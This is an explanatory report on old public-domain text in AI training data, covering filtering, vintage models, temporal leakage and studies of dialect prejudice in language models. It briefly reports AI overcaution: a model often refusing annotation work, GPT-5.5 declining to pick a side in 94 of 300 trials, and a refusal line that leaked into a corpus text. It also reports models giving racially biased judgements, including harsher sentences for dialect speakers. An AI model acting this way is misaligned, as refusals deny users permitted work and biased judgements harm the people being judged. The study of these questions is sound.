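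## Public-domain books and newspapers in training corpora

A developer can get nearly a million library books far more easily than Google got Spirit's messages, because the books are in the public domain, meaning that copyright no longer protects them. Google had to win an auction, settle with a union and get a judge's approval before it could train on the messages. Most of the people named in the books are dead, so privacy is rarely an obstacle. But many writers of the 1880s held views on race, women and religion that few publishers would print today, and a model that learns to predict their sentences may learn those views too.

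### Why lawful corpora tend to be old

American copyright in older works lasts 95 years from publication, so in 2026 anyone can use a book published before 1931. Most European countries count 70 years from the author's death instead. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) applied these rules to a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. When they could not identify an author, they allowed for another 70 years of life after publication and then 70 years of copyright. This caution restricted several European collections to older text, from before 1884.

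Plenty of modern text is also free to use, including government documents, open-access papers, computer code and Wikipedia. Common Pile, an English-only corpus of 1 trillion tokens released by another group in 2025, draws on various recent sources, including web pages whose licences allow reuse. A lawful corpus therefore doesn't have to be old, but it tends to be when developers want books and journalism, because nearly all modern ones are under copyright. Web text is also getting harder to use. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restrict the crawling of 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

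### Three collections of old text

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. Two decades later, a group at Harvard Law School's library retrieved the scans, checked their copyright status and released 983,004 volumes as a dataset, 91% of the 1,075,899 on Google's list. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) report in *Institutional Books 1.0* that 60% of the volumes on the full list date from 1820 to 1920 and 32% have no usable date. Of the volumes with a date, 89% come from that century. About half the volumes are in English. The text was first released under a non-commercial licence.

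The same group worked with Boston Public Library on newspapers. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2026) describes software that cuts each scanned page into separate items, reads the text and sorts the items by type. The group ran it on 1,473,635 pages. Advertisements supply about a third of the tokens, so a model trained on this text learns how shopkeepers addressed housewives as well as what editors thought of Congress.

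Common Corpus, assembled by the Paris company PleIAs, is much larger. Old books and newspapers make up 44% of it, and the rest is mostly government documents, science and code.

| Collection | Old text (tokens) | Dates | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | Mostly 1820–1920 | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Common Corpus (cultural part) | 886 billion | Mostly 18th and 19th centuries | A French state project backed by the Ministry of Culture |
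| Boston newspapers | 16.3 billion | 1795–1930 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street |

### How much of a modern training mix is this?

Langlais and colleagues put the training sets of well-documented models from around 2025, such as DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4, at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. The three collections total 1.14 trillion. If a developer used all three once, old text would make up 3% to 8% of the training data, and Institutional Books alone 0.7% to 1.7%.

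For most chatbots the real share is probably lower, perhaps 1% or less. The collections probably share many books, a developer who wants only English would discard half of Harvard's, and quality filters tend to remove badly scanned pages. But a developer can repeat a source several times or save it for a late stage of training, when less other text dilutes it. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of K2-V2, an open-weight reasoning model, used Harvard's books in mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining run. A few research models learn almost entirely from these collections.

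Outsiders can't replace this estimate with a measurement, because the developers of the leading chatbots generally don't publish how much text they took from each source, how often they repeated it or what they filtered out. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta helped pay for the Harvard group's work, but their funding doesn't show what they trained on.

### Why filters built for the web fail

Developers often remove abusive text with a toxicity classifier, a small model that scores each passage for offensiveness. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested an existing classifier on the old part of Common Corpus. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.99 to Bible verses about which animals the Israelites may eat and 0.97 to a French text about the inscription on a church bell from 1753. It also gave a high score to a newspaper page with management advice, a baking powder advertisement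 and a census report, apparently because the page contained "fear, hate and strike" and the word "army".

The classifier had learned to recognize abuse on the modern web, where capital letters and violent words are useful clues. It is less reliable on old text, which has archaic grammar, scanning errors and inscriptions in capitals. Lists of banned words are no better. Arnett and colleagues found that in one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or some other animal. A developer who relied on these tools could easily remove the Bible and keep a polite essay arguing that women should not vote.

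### Scoring prejudice from 0 to 3

Arnett and colleagues therefore built their own filter. It scores each passage on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The four possible scores are roughly as follows:

- 0: the passage promotes no bias or violence, though it may describe them objectively.
- 1: it implies a biased belief or hints at violence.
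- 2: it states a biased belief clearly, but without aggression and without trying to spread it.
- 3: it promotes hatred, superiority or violence, or makes a persuasive case for a stereotype.

The researchers scored 15 passages from American newspapers by hand, then compared three language models' scores with their own. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 because Claude 3 Haiku often refused or scored too high and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama then scored 2 million passages in nine languages, and the researchers used about 641,000 of them to train a much smaller model, Celadon, to imitate Llama. Celadon processes 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for Llama, which makes it practical for a corpus of this size.

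Most passages scored 0 on every dimension. On each dimension except violence, Llama generally gave fewer than 5% of passages a score above 0, and no more than 3% scored 3. Violence scores were higher because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event, and old newspapers contain many reports of murders and accidents.

These rates are lower than one might expect for the period. Most old text may be harmless, since market prices and shipping news fill much of a newspaper. The scale may also miss much of what a historian would call prejudice.

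### Keep, warn or rewrite

The policy adds up a passage's five scores:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0–3, with no single 3 | Keep as it is |
| A single 3 and nothing else, or a total of 4–6 | Add a warning written by a language model |
| 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite it |

Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds because they consider over-correction almost as damaging as under-correction. But they add the scores, and two dimensions can contribute at most 6 points, so a passage must score on at least three to reach 7. An essay that argues for white supremacy but scores on no other dimension gets 3 points and a warning, however extreme it is. A clearly racist remark in a calm tone gets 2 points, and the policy keeps it without a warning.

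Rewriting can also falsify the record. One example supplied with the rewriting instructions is an 1889 newspaper item about John Langston, a Black candidate contesting a seat in Congress. The journalist predicted that Langston would never get the seat and joked, using a slur, that the government was good at "disposing of" Black politicians to please white Republicans. The rewritten version replaces this insult with praise for the government's skill at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders".

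The other example criticises white Southerners who left all manual labour to Black workers. The rewrite changes "whites" and "blacks" to "landowners" and "laborers", so a model trained on it would not learn that the arrangement had anything to do with race. The researchers' own scores total 3 points for the first passage and 2 for the second, so under the policy the first should have received only a warning and the second should have been left unchanged.

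### How reliable are the scores?

The results all depend on 15 passages that people scored, and the scores are inconsistent. A report of a fight between Native American men and shopkeepers gets 0 for origin bias in one appendix and 2 in another. An item about tramps who rob a farmer gets 1 because it might encourage prejudice against homeless people, but an article that calls tramps a danger and says some "do not hesitate at murder" gets 0. The reason given for that 0 is that the word "Chinaman" is outdated but harmless in context, yet the word doesn't appear in the article or in two other passages with the same note. A column that tells women to skip rope to stay slim gets 3 for gender bias.

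Some of this is understandable, since reasonable people would disagree about the skipping column. Such disagreements would average out, or at least become measurable, with thousands of passages and several annotators, but with only 15 passages they can determine which model looks most accurate. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to have people check Llama's 2 million annotations.

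Llama also misreads historical passages. In one, a journalist demands that the state free women from convents and warns readers never to trust a priest, but Llama's explanation of its gender score describes women who want to leave prison. Another passage uses "Gentile", the Mormons' ordinary word for non-Mormons. Llama classified it as a slur and gave the passage a 3 for religious discrimination. A historian would have caught both mistakes but could not have read all 2 million passages.

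Celadon adds errors of its own. Its race scores matched Llama's on about 95% of the test passages, but a program that always answered 0 would have matched on about 92%. Of the 2,565 passages that Llama gave a 3 for race, the worst score, Celadon gave 64% a 3 and 21% a 0, which marks them as harmless.

A corpus of old newspapers can contain a little text from the 2020s. Among the examples labelled as coming from public-domain American newspapers is a story about a white supremacist who was radicalised online and recruits on social media. Another example is a well-known anti-Catholic forgery, an oath in which a Jesuit swears to murder Protestants. It ends with the words "I can't fulfill that request" and an offer to help with something else. The likely cause is the language model that PleIAs used to correct scanning errors. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that on badly damaged pages it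 can rewrite text instead of correcting it. The Boston newspapers have a milder version of the problem, because their text-reading model sometimes guesses missing letters or words.

A better classifier would still miss norms that no single passage expresses. Suppose a town's newspaper prints an obituary for every shopkeeper and none for their servants. Each obituary is kind and accurate, and each scores 0 on all five dimensions. A model trained on fifty years of them could learn that shopkeepers' lives are worth describing and servants' are not. A classifier that reads one passage at a time can't detect this, because the omission is visible only across the whole set of obituaries.

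### How much should developers remove?

The best-known evidence against heavy filtering comes from C4, a web corpus that excludes every page containing any word from a list of obscenities. Arnett and colleagues cite *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 audit of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, for the finding that filters aimed at pornography also remove text about LGBTQ people and text in African American English. A word list excludes a page whether the word is used as an insult or as a self-description, so a filter meant to protect minorities can leave a model with less of their own writing.

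Filtering old text is at least as risky as filtering modern text. An abolitionist pamphlet quotes slaveholders at length to argue against them, so a filter that deletes the quotations also deletes the argument. Old text is also scarcer, and someone who trains only on public-domain material may not be able to replace what a filter removes.

The Harvard group prefers to label text and leave the decision to users. Its newspaper software marks terms for race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship, using word lists that the Library of Congress and its partners compiled, but deletes nothing. Cargnelutti and colleagues call this matching "naive" and warn against judging a text by it. Lowry-Duda and colleagues take a similar approach to the books. They argue that the usual methods for cleaning web text delete too much, and they label each paragraph with its language, whether it duplicates another,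 and a measure called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(next token | text so far) / number of bytes

The probabilities come from a small modern language model. Garbled scans score high because the model can't predict them, and endless repetition scores low. Lowry-Duda and colleagues stress that the score measures predictability, not value, since mathematics and rare languages also score high. They also supply a ready-made plain version that leaves out the most and least predictable tenth of each book's paragraphs, and many people will presumably download that one. This filter may remove some dialect and unusual opinions along with the garbled pages, but it will probably keep conventional prejudices written in good English because they are easy to predict.

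The case for removing more harmful text is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its own chatbot can check each answer before the user sees it, but nobody can enforce that check once anyone can download the model. Arnett and colleagues point out that people have cheaply undone the safety training of such models. Because these safeguards are easy to remove, what the model learned in pretraining matters more. Langlais and colleagues add that training on unfiltered old text would put harmful language back into circulation.

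The scarcity argument is also weak for large developers. Deleting the worst 3% of Common Corpus's old text would remove about 27 billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of a 36-trillion-token training set. A large company could delete that much, and make many mistakes in choosing what to delete, without shrinking its training set much. But it could just as easily leave out old text altogether, and then its model's information about the 19th century would come mainly from later writers.

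For a general-purpose chatbot, labelling old texts seems better than rewriting them. Rewriting an article puts false history into the training data, while a developer who regrets a label can ignore it. Developers who delete texts can at least be honest about what is missing by publishing a list.

### What anyone has measured

Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on their filtered text, so their results describe the corpus, not its effect on a model. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and tested them on grammar, choosing the right ending for a story, and everyday cause and effect. The models did about as well as others of their size, but none of the tests measured values. Comparing the two models with each other wouldn't isolate the effect of the training text either, because they also differ in size.

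The closest evidence concerns modern text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models on differently filtered versions of the same corpora. They found a trade-off between a model's performance on standard tests and its risk of producing toxic text. This makes it likely that filtering old text would also change a model's behaviour, but old records might pass on subtler things than toxic language.

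Nobody seems to have tested the warnings, and their effect may depend on where they are placed. If a warning comes before a racist passage, the model learns that such text follows warnings and may be less likely to produce it after an ordinary question. Google used a related method for PaLM 2, adding special markers to part of the training text based on a toxicity classifier. If the warning comes afterwards, the model learns to write the racist passage and then add a warning.

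## Models trained only on old text

Old books make up a small part of most training sets, and outsiders cannot remove them to see what changes. Several research groups have instead trained models only on old text. These vintage models are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on inherited values, because a researcher can put the same question to one of them and to a model trained mostly on new text. The comparison is more reliable when the two models are alike in other respects, and one pair is fairly closely matched.

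### A model from 1930 and its twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court opinions. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

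The model trained on old text and its modern twin are about equally good at basic language and arithmetic. The modern twin does better on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap.

Talkie and its modern twin were trained on text that differs in kind and quality as well as date. FineWeb includes chatty web forums, whereas talkie's corpus includes 19th-century patents and had to be transcribed entirely from paper. The team found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. So if the modern twin wrote more kindly about immigrants, the cause could be the date of its text, the kind of text or the cleaner spelling.

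TypewriterLM's training text ends earlier, in 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about two and a half passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Scanned books from Harvard Library make up 97.7% of that corpus. The rest is mostly British Library books, with a little from parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and Old Bailey trials. TypewriterLM has no counterpart trained on modern text. Ranke-4B, from a team of economic historians, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946, so its models can be compared with one another.

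### How later text gets in

All these projects struggle with temporal leakage, the presence of later text in a corpus meant to stop at a given date. A scan of an 1850 sermon can include a library's ownership stamp, a donor's note or a catalogue number from a century later. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove such additions.

Wrong dates do more damage because they let in whole volumes. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so a 1965 volume of a journal founded in 1890 passes a 1913 cutoff. TypewriterLM gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both to volumes misdated in this way. The problem is worse in classical Chinese collections, where many files have no date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This method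 put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the 6th century.

A correctly dated work can also contain later writing. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to old books, and translators produce new versions of them. One Chinese medical classic in Liu's final corpus still has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) used a catalogue for part of a Polish corpus ending in 1918. The catalogue recorded when an author wrote but not when a translator did, so the corpus included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s.

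Filters catch much of the later text that slips into the training data, but not all of it. The talkie team's filter looked for anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier, smaller version of the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The released model contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A stricter filter would also discard genuine old text, because some of it mentions later dates. Kocur found a 1908 report of a loan due for repayment by 1968 and a 1905 comic story set in 1953.

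Later introductions to old books may be the most troublesome kind of leak for a study of values. A 1990 preface that apologises for a Victorian novelist's treatment of servants gives the model a modern attitude without mentioning any modern event. Luo and colleagues concede that their tests may miss social values from after 1913.

### Measuring surprise

The usual test for leakage measures how low a probability a model assigns to descriptions of later events. A word that the model gives a probability of 1 in 2 adds 1 bit to the total, and a word at 1 in 8 adds 3 bits. Researchers divide the total by the length of the text in bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters. The result is in bits per byte, the unit that the Harvard group used to find garbled scans. It allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

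Suppose that an old model and a modern one both read "Men land on the Moon", which is 20 bytes long with its spaces:

| Word | Old model's probability | Bits | Modern model's probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1/128 | 7 | 1/128 | 7 |
| land | 1/256 | 8 | 1/64 | 6 |
| on | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moon | 1/32,768 | 15 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 32 | | 16 |

The old model's surprise is 32/20 = 1.6 bits per byte, and the modern model's is 16/20 = 0.8. Nearly all of the difference comes from one word.

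Levine and colleagues ran this test on almost 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several vintage models, while a modern model's surprise stayed nearly flat.

The researchers also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. By the strict standard, which required the right year and some correct detail, talkie's chat version recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none after it. The better of two TypewriterLM chat versions recalled 6.2% before its cutoff and 0.1% after. Because TypewriterLM missed 94% of the events before its cutoff, its failure on later events is weak evidence that no later text got into its corpus.

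Measuring a model's surprise at later terms can also mislead. The surprise of Kocur's largest model at the Polish for "second world war" is only 0.73 bits per byte, because each word was ordinary in 1900, whereas its surprise at the initials of the Soviet secret police is 8.17. Liu searched his corpus with new keywords and found at least four whole books from after 1840, his intended cutoff, that none of his tests on the model had revealed.

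Still, Liu ran one of the few experiments in this field in which only the records change. He trained small models of the same design on two versions of his corpus, one with later court records added. For the model trained without those records, surprise relative to a modern model was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For the model trained with them, the figure was 1.16. The two models began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin. This meets the third part of the test for inheritance, that changing the records changes the model, but only for knowledge of events, not for values.

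### Prejudice with and without a leading prompt

Kocur made the most careful attempt to count prejudice in a vintage model. He trained three small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. When he gave them the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the period, the middle-sized model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest imitated a statistical report, with figures that contradict each other. Kocur notes that the prompt names the topic, so this shows only that a user can get the models to produce such text.

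He then gave the largest model 2,577 openings from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. A word list flagged such a group in 320 of the continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of the 320, in random order, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that proportion holds for the rest, about 1.2% of all the continuations are prejudiced. Because only 32 were read, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3%.

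One person made all those judgements. Kocur also had five current language models judge a slightly earlier set of flagged continuations, and the share labelled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9% depending on the model. He reports no matching count for a modern Polish model, so the screen can't show how much of the prejudice is specific to the period. The screen does suggest that a model can learn from a prejudiced press and still write mostly about exhibitions, births and millers' meetings, as the newspapers did.

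### "Progress" and "empire"

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875 and looked for old values in its associations between words. They made a flat map of its internal representations of fifty words connected with civilisation and empire. "Progress" was near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". On the equivalent map for BERT, a modern model, it was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

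The result is plausible, since Victorian politicians did justify conquest as progress, but the evidence for it is thin. The mapping method, t-SNE, reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and the layout can change with its settings. The researchers chose the fifty words because of their link to empire, so "progress" had many imperial words to appear near. BERT also has a different design and training task, so the two maps might differ even if both models had been trained on the same text. A model with the same design and training task, but trained on modern text, would have been a much better comparison.

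Grigorian and Yaghoobian also sometimes interpret their model's output too generously. When they prompted it about a computer, it wrote about an enlarged right lung full of pus. They explain this as a chain of Victorian associations from calculation through mortality statistics to disease, but a small model that had become incoherent could have produced the same sentence.

### Bestsellers by decade

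It takes less computing to start from a finished modern model and train it a little further on old books. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), using 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s. They made seven versions of each of three models, one for each decade. Each version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times each, and GPT-4 sorted the answers.

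One strength of the design is that all seven versions of a model start out identical, so differences between them must come from the novels or from chance. The chief executive was a woman in 8% of answers from the 1950s version and 22% from the 2010s version. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the novels.

Chance is a plausible alternative explanation, though, because 8% of 50 answers is four and 22% is eleven. The researchers link a rise from 4% to 12% in the 1990s to third-wave feminism, but that is a change from two answers to six. They also link the attacks of September 11, 2001 to a rise in answers that blamed Muslims for defacing a monument, from 26% in the 1990s version to 38% in the 2000s version. But the figure was already 36% in the 1980s version and 34% in the 1960s version. With 500 answers per sentence and several training runs per decade, the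 researchers could have separated trends like these from noise.

The starting models had probably already been trained on many of the novels. Depending on the decade, 59% to 92% of the titles appear in Books3, the set of pirated books in the Pile. Each version therefore combines a decade's fiction with what the modern model had already learned.

### Nine centuries of moral change

*ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, applies the same method over a much longer timescale and for a different purpose. The researchers worry that AI systems could lock in today's morality, including mistakes that later generations would condemn, as people now condemn slavery. To study this, they further trained Llama 3 models on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st. These models stand in for users from each century in three tasks for an AI system: keeping up with users' values as they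 change, predicting how those values will change, and dealing with the way its own advice changes them.

The simplest way to make such a prediction is to extend the last step:

predicted value = current value + (current value − previous value)

If approval of beating children scores 80 in one century's model and 60 in the next, the formula predicts 40. But the formula cannot distinguish progress from decline, so if approval had risen from 60 to 80, it would predict 100.

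The scores also depend on how well the models represent their centuries. The surviving writing of the 13th century comes from a much narrower group of people than the writing of the 20th, so a change in who wrote can look like a change in what people valued. Llama 3 had also been trained on text about all nine centuries before its extra training began. Liu cites earlier work by the literary scholar Ted Underwood and others arguing that such extra training does not remove anachronism. *ProgressGym* is therefore more useful for testing methods of following moral change than as a record of how morality changed.

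### Modern judges for an old model

Models like talkie avoid this problem in pretraining, but it returns in post-training because modern people and AI usually write or grade the example chats.

The talkie team first turned period etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias into questions and answers. Next, talkie answered a range of new prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained talkie to give more answers like the preferred ones. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

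Levine and colleagues admit that using a modern AI model to judge talkie's answers during training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the smaller version wrote in listicles. Opinions might shift in the same way. Suppose someone asks whether a wife should obey her husband, and talkie writes one answer that says yes and another that politely weighs both sides. If the judge prefers the second, training nudges talkie towards the manners of a 2026 chatbot, even though the judge was asked only about following instructions. The team hopes to use vintage models as judges in future.

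TypewriterLM's developers created the answers in its chat training data before the questions. They built each answer from a passage written before 1913, and a program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in the passage or on a short list of words like "the" and "thou". Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them. The 1913 model learned from those examples to write questions, which produced another 287,860 question-answer pairs. The resulting chat versions are only slightly worse at conversation than GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model that learned from answers a modern AI wrote freely.

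This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern taste can still get in because an AI judge ranked the answers and filtered the pairs. The program also checked only words, not claims, so it could pass an answer saying that women should vote if the old texts used the same words to argue that they should not.

### A past society or its surviving print

Some psychologists hope to use vintage models as stand-ins for people who can no longer answer a survey. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) doubt that this will work, because published writing comes disproportionately from elites and a model may blur the differences between the people who did write. Their benchmark shows that these differences could be too large for one answer to represent the period. One question is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. In 1882 a colonial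 commission gave Macaulay the credit, but in 1922 an Indian nationalist historian wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, well before Macaulay's famous memorandum.

The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. For models whose probabilities they could inspect, Underwood and colleagues checked whether the model found an authentic period answer more likely than several wrong or anachronistic ones. They included both of the talkie twins:

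| Share of questions right | talkie | talkie after post-training | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5% | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Passages in a stated period voice | 24.9% | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

Training on old text clearly makes a model fit old writing better. Post-training hardly changed talkie's scores for period writing, which suggests that Claude had limited influence on its style. But post-training turned talkie's lead in knowledge over its modern twin into a deficit.

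When the models had to write their own answers in a period voice, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. But the newest chatbots exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past, so someone who asks one for a Victorian opinion may get a caricature. For example, they put "thee" and "thou" in novels that would not have used them, and make female characters too pious.

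The corpora support the worry about elites. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the texts behind *TIMECAPSULE*, and "he", "him" and "his" appear five times as often as "she" and "her". Four fifths of Kocur's Polish text comes from a single digital library, and he left out the National Library's newspapers because its server blocked access when he was collecting.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie complete twelve moral statements adapted from opinion surveys. It called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", for instance, because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". For eight of the statements, they could compare talkie's usual verdict with an early Gallup poll, a rare check against what ordinary people thought. The model matched the majority on five, but coin tosses would match at least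 five about a third of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some of the mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion.

On this evidence, a vintage model is a poor substitute for a survey of people in 1930. It is better suited to studying institutional values, because publishers, courts and parliaments produced much of the text and their norms determined what got printed. Opinions that rarely reached print, such as a maid's view of her employer, are mostly missing from the model.

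### What the twins could settle

Yakura and colleagues also put their twelve statements to GPT-5.5, and it disagreed with talkie on ten. They had picked contested topics, so this result is weak evidence of how much the two models disagree about morality in general. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie, and OpenAI had given it its own post-training. It declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early trials, so the researchers made it choose between two verdicts. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the version of talkie that gave the verdicts had been post-trained, which matters because Claude helped to shape the chat version.

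Using the twins would remove most of these problems. Yakura and colleagues mention them as a closer comparison but did not use them. Levine and colleagues compared the twins' ability, and Underwood and colleagues compared how well they fit period writing. None of the three groups reports whether the twins make different moral judgements.

A researcher could give talkie and its modern twin, before any post-training, the opening "For a married woman to take a paid job is" and compare the probabilities of "wrong" and "right" as the next word. If talkie gives "wrong" four times the probability of "right", and the modern twin gives it half, the change of text has shifted the odds by a factor of eight. She would also need to test neutral openings, such as "To eat bread with dinner is", in case old books use the word "wrong" more often in general.

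A large shift across many such openings would be good evidence that the training text, rather than post-training or the model's design, produced the judgements. She still would not know which property of the text was responsible. To separate the effect of date from that of genre, she would need a third model trained on modern books and newspapers, ideally with scanning errors added. She would also need a second training run of each twin to allow for chance.

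The Ranke-4B models offer another way to isolate the effect of date, because their training text ends in different years. If the odds on the married woman's job changed steadily from the 1913 model to the 1946 model, web pages could not explain the change, because none of the models was trained on any.

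## 1930s stereotypes in modern chat models

Vintage models are easiest to compare before post-training, but few people use a chatbot in that state, so old attitudes in the training text matter to users mainly if they survive post-training. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that post-training had removed only overt prejudice. Models that praised Black people when asked about them directly still attached insults to people who wrote in a Black dialect, and the insults resembled those that American students had chosen in 1933.

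### The same message in two dialects

Linguists have long tested attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings of two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models, comparing standard American English with African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. For example, the "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" shows that this happens regularly.

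The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard English. They put both versions into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For each adjective, they then calculated:

association = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ p(adjective | dialect textᵢ) / p(adjective | standard textᵢ) ]

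Here n is the number of pairs. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.2% after the standard version. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41. A positive average means the model links "lazy" with the dialect, and zero means the dialect makes no difference. Because the two texts have the same meaning, their content can't explain the gap. The researchers got similar results with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, a more realistic test because people who speak differently often write about different things.

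The adjectives came from a well-known series of surveys. In 1933 psychologists gave 100 college students a list of adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described each ethnic group. Others repeated the survey in 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the answers about Black Americans became more favourable over time.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released between 2019 and 2023. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that Princeton students chose to describe Black Americans in 1933 and 1951. The students also chose some compliments, such as "musical", while the models added "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive". The models' agreement with the students was highest for the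 1933 survey, fell with each later survey and was close to chance for 2012.

The researchers also had the models match 84 occupations to the writers of the tweets. The models linked the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of a job's link to the dialect accounted for 19% of the variation in job prestige.

In two imaginary trials, the only evidence about the defendant was a text in one dialect or the other. The models convicted 68.7% of the dialect's speakers of an unspecified crime, compared with 62.1% of standard speakers. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the dialect's speakers to death rather than life imprisonment, compared with 22.8% of standard speakers. Convicting most defendants on the evidence of a single text is a poor simulation of a court,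 so these figures are better treated as another measure of association than as a forecast of real verdicts.

### What feedback training changed

To see what human feedback had done, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They took the adjectives each model linked most strongly with Black Americans and averaged their favourability on a scale from −2 to 2:

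| How the prompt indicated race | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It named the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only through dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The large improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the small one in the second could easily be due to chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but more hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against the racism they know about, and that the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

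However, the conclusion about feedback rests on one comparison, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which probably differ in other ways too. All of these models are now obsolete.

### Newer models

The most extensive test of more recent models is by Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*. Between January and March 2026 he put yes-or-no questions about short texts to 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He used 35 pairs of texts, identical except for dialect. This is how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English:

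| Question | Average change (percentage points) | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable? | −30.5 | 19 |
| Intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 |
| Self-disciplined? | −14.8 | 16 |
| Angry? | +15.3 | 19 |
| Toxic? | +9.1 | 18 |

The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Many employers would call a message with "ain't" in it unprofessional, and a model that gives the same rating may only reflect that convention. Törnberg replies that the dialect follows rules as strict as any other's, so the convention is itself a prejudice. The answers about intelligence and self-discipline are better evidence of a stereotype because they are about the writer rather than the wording.

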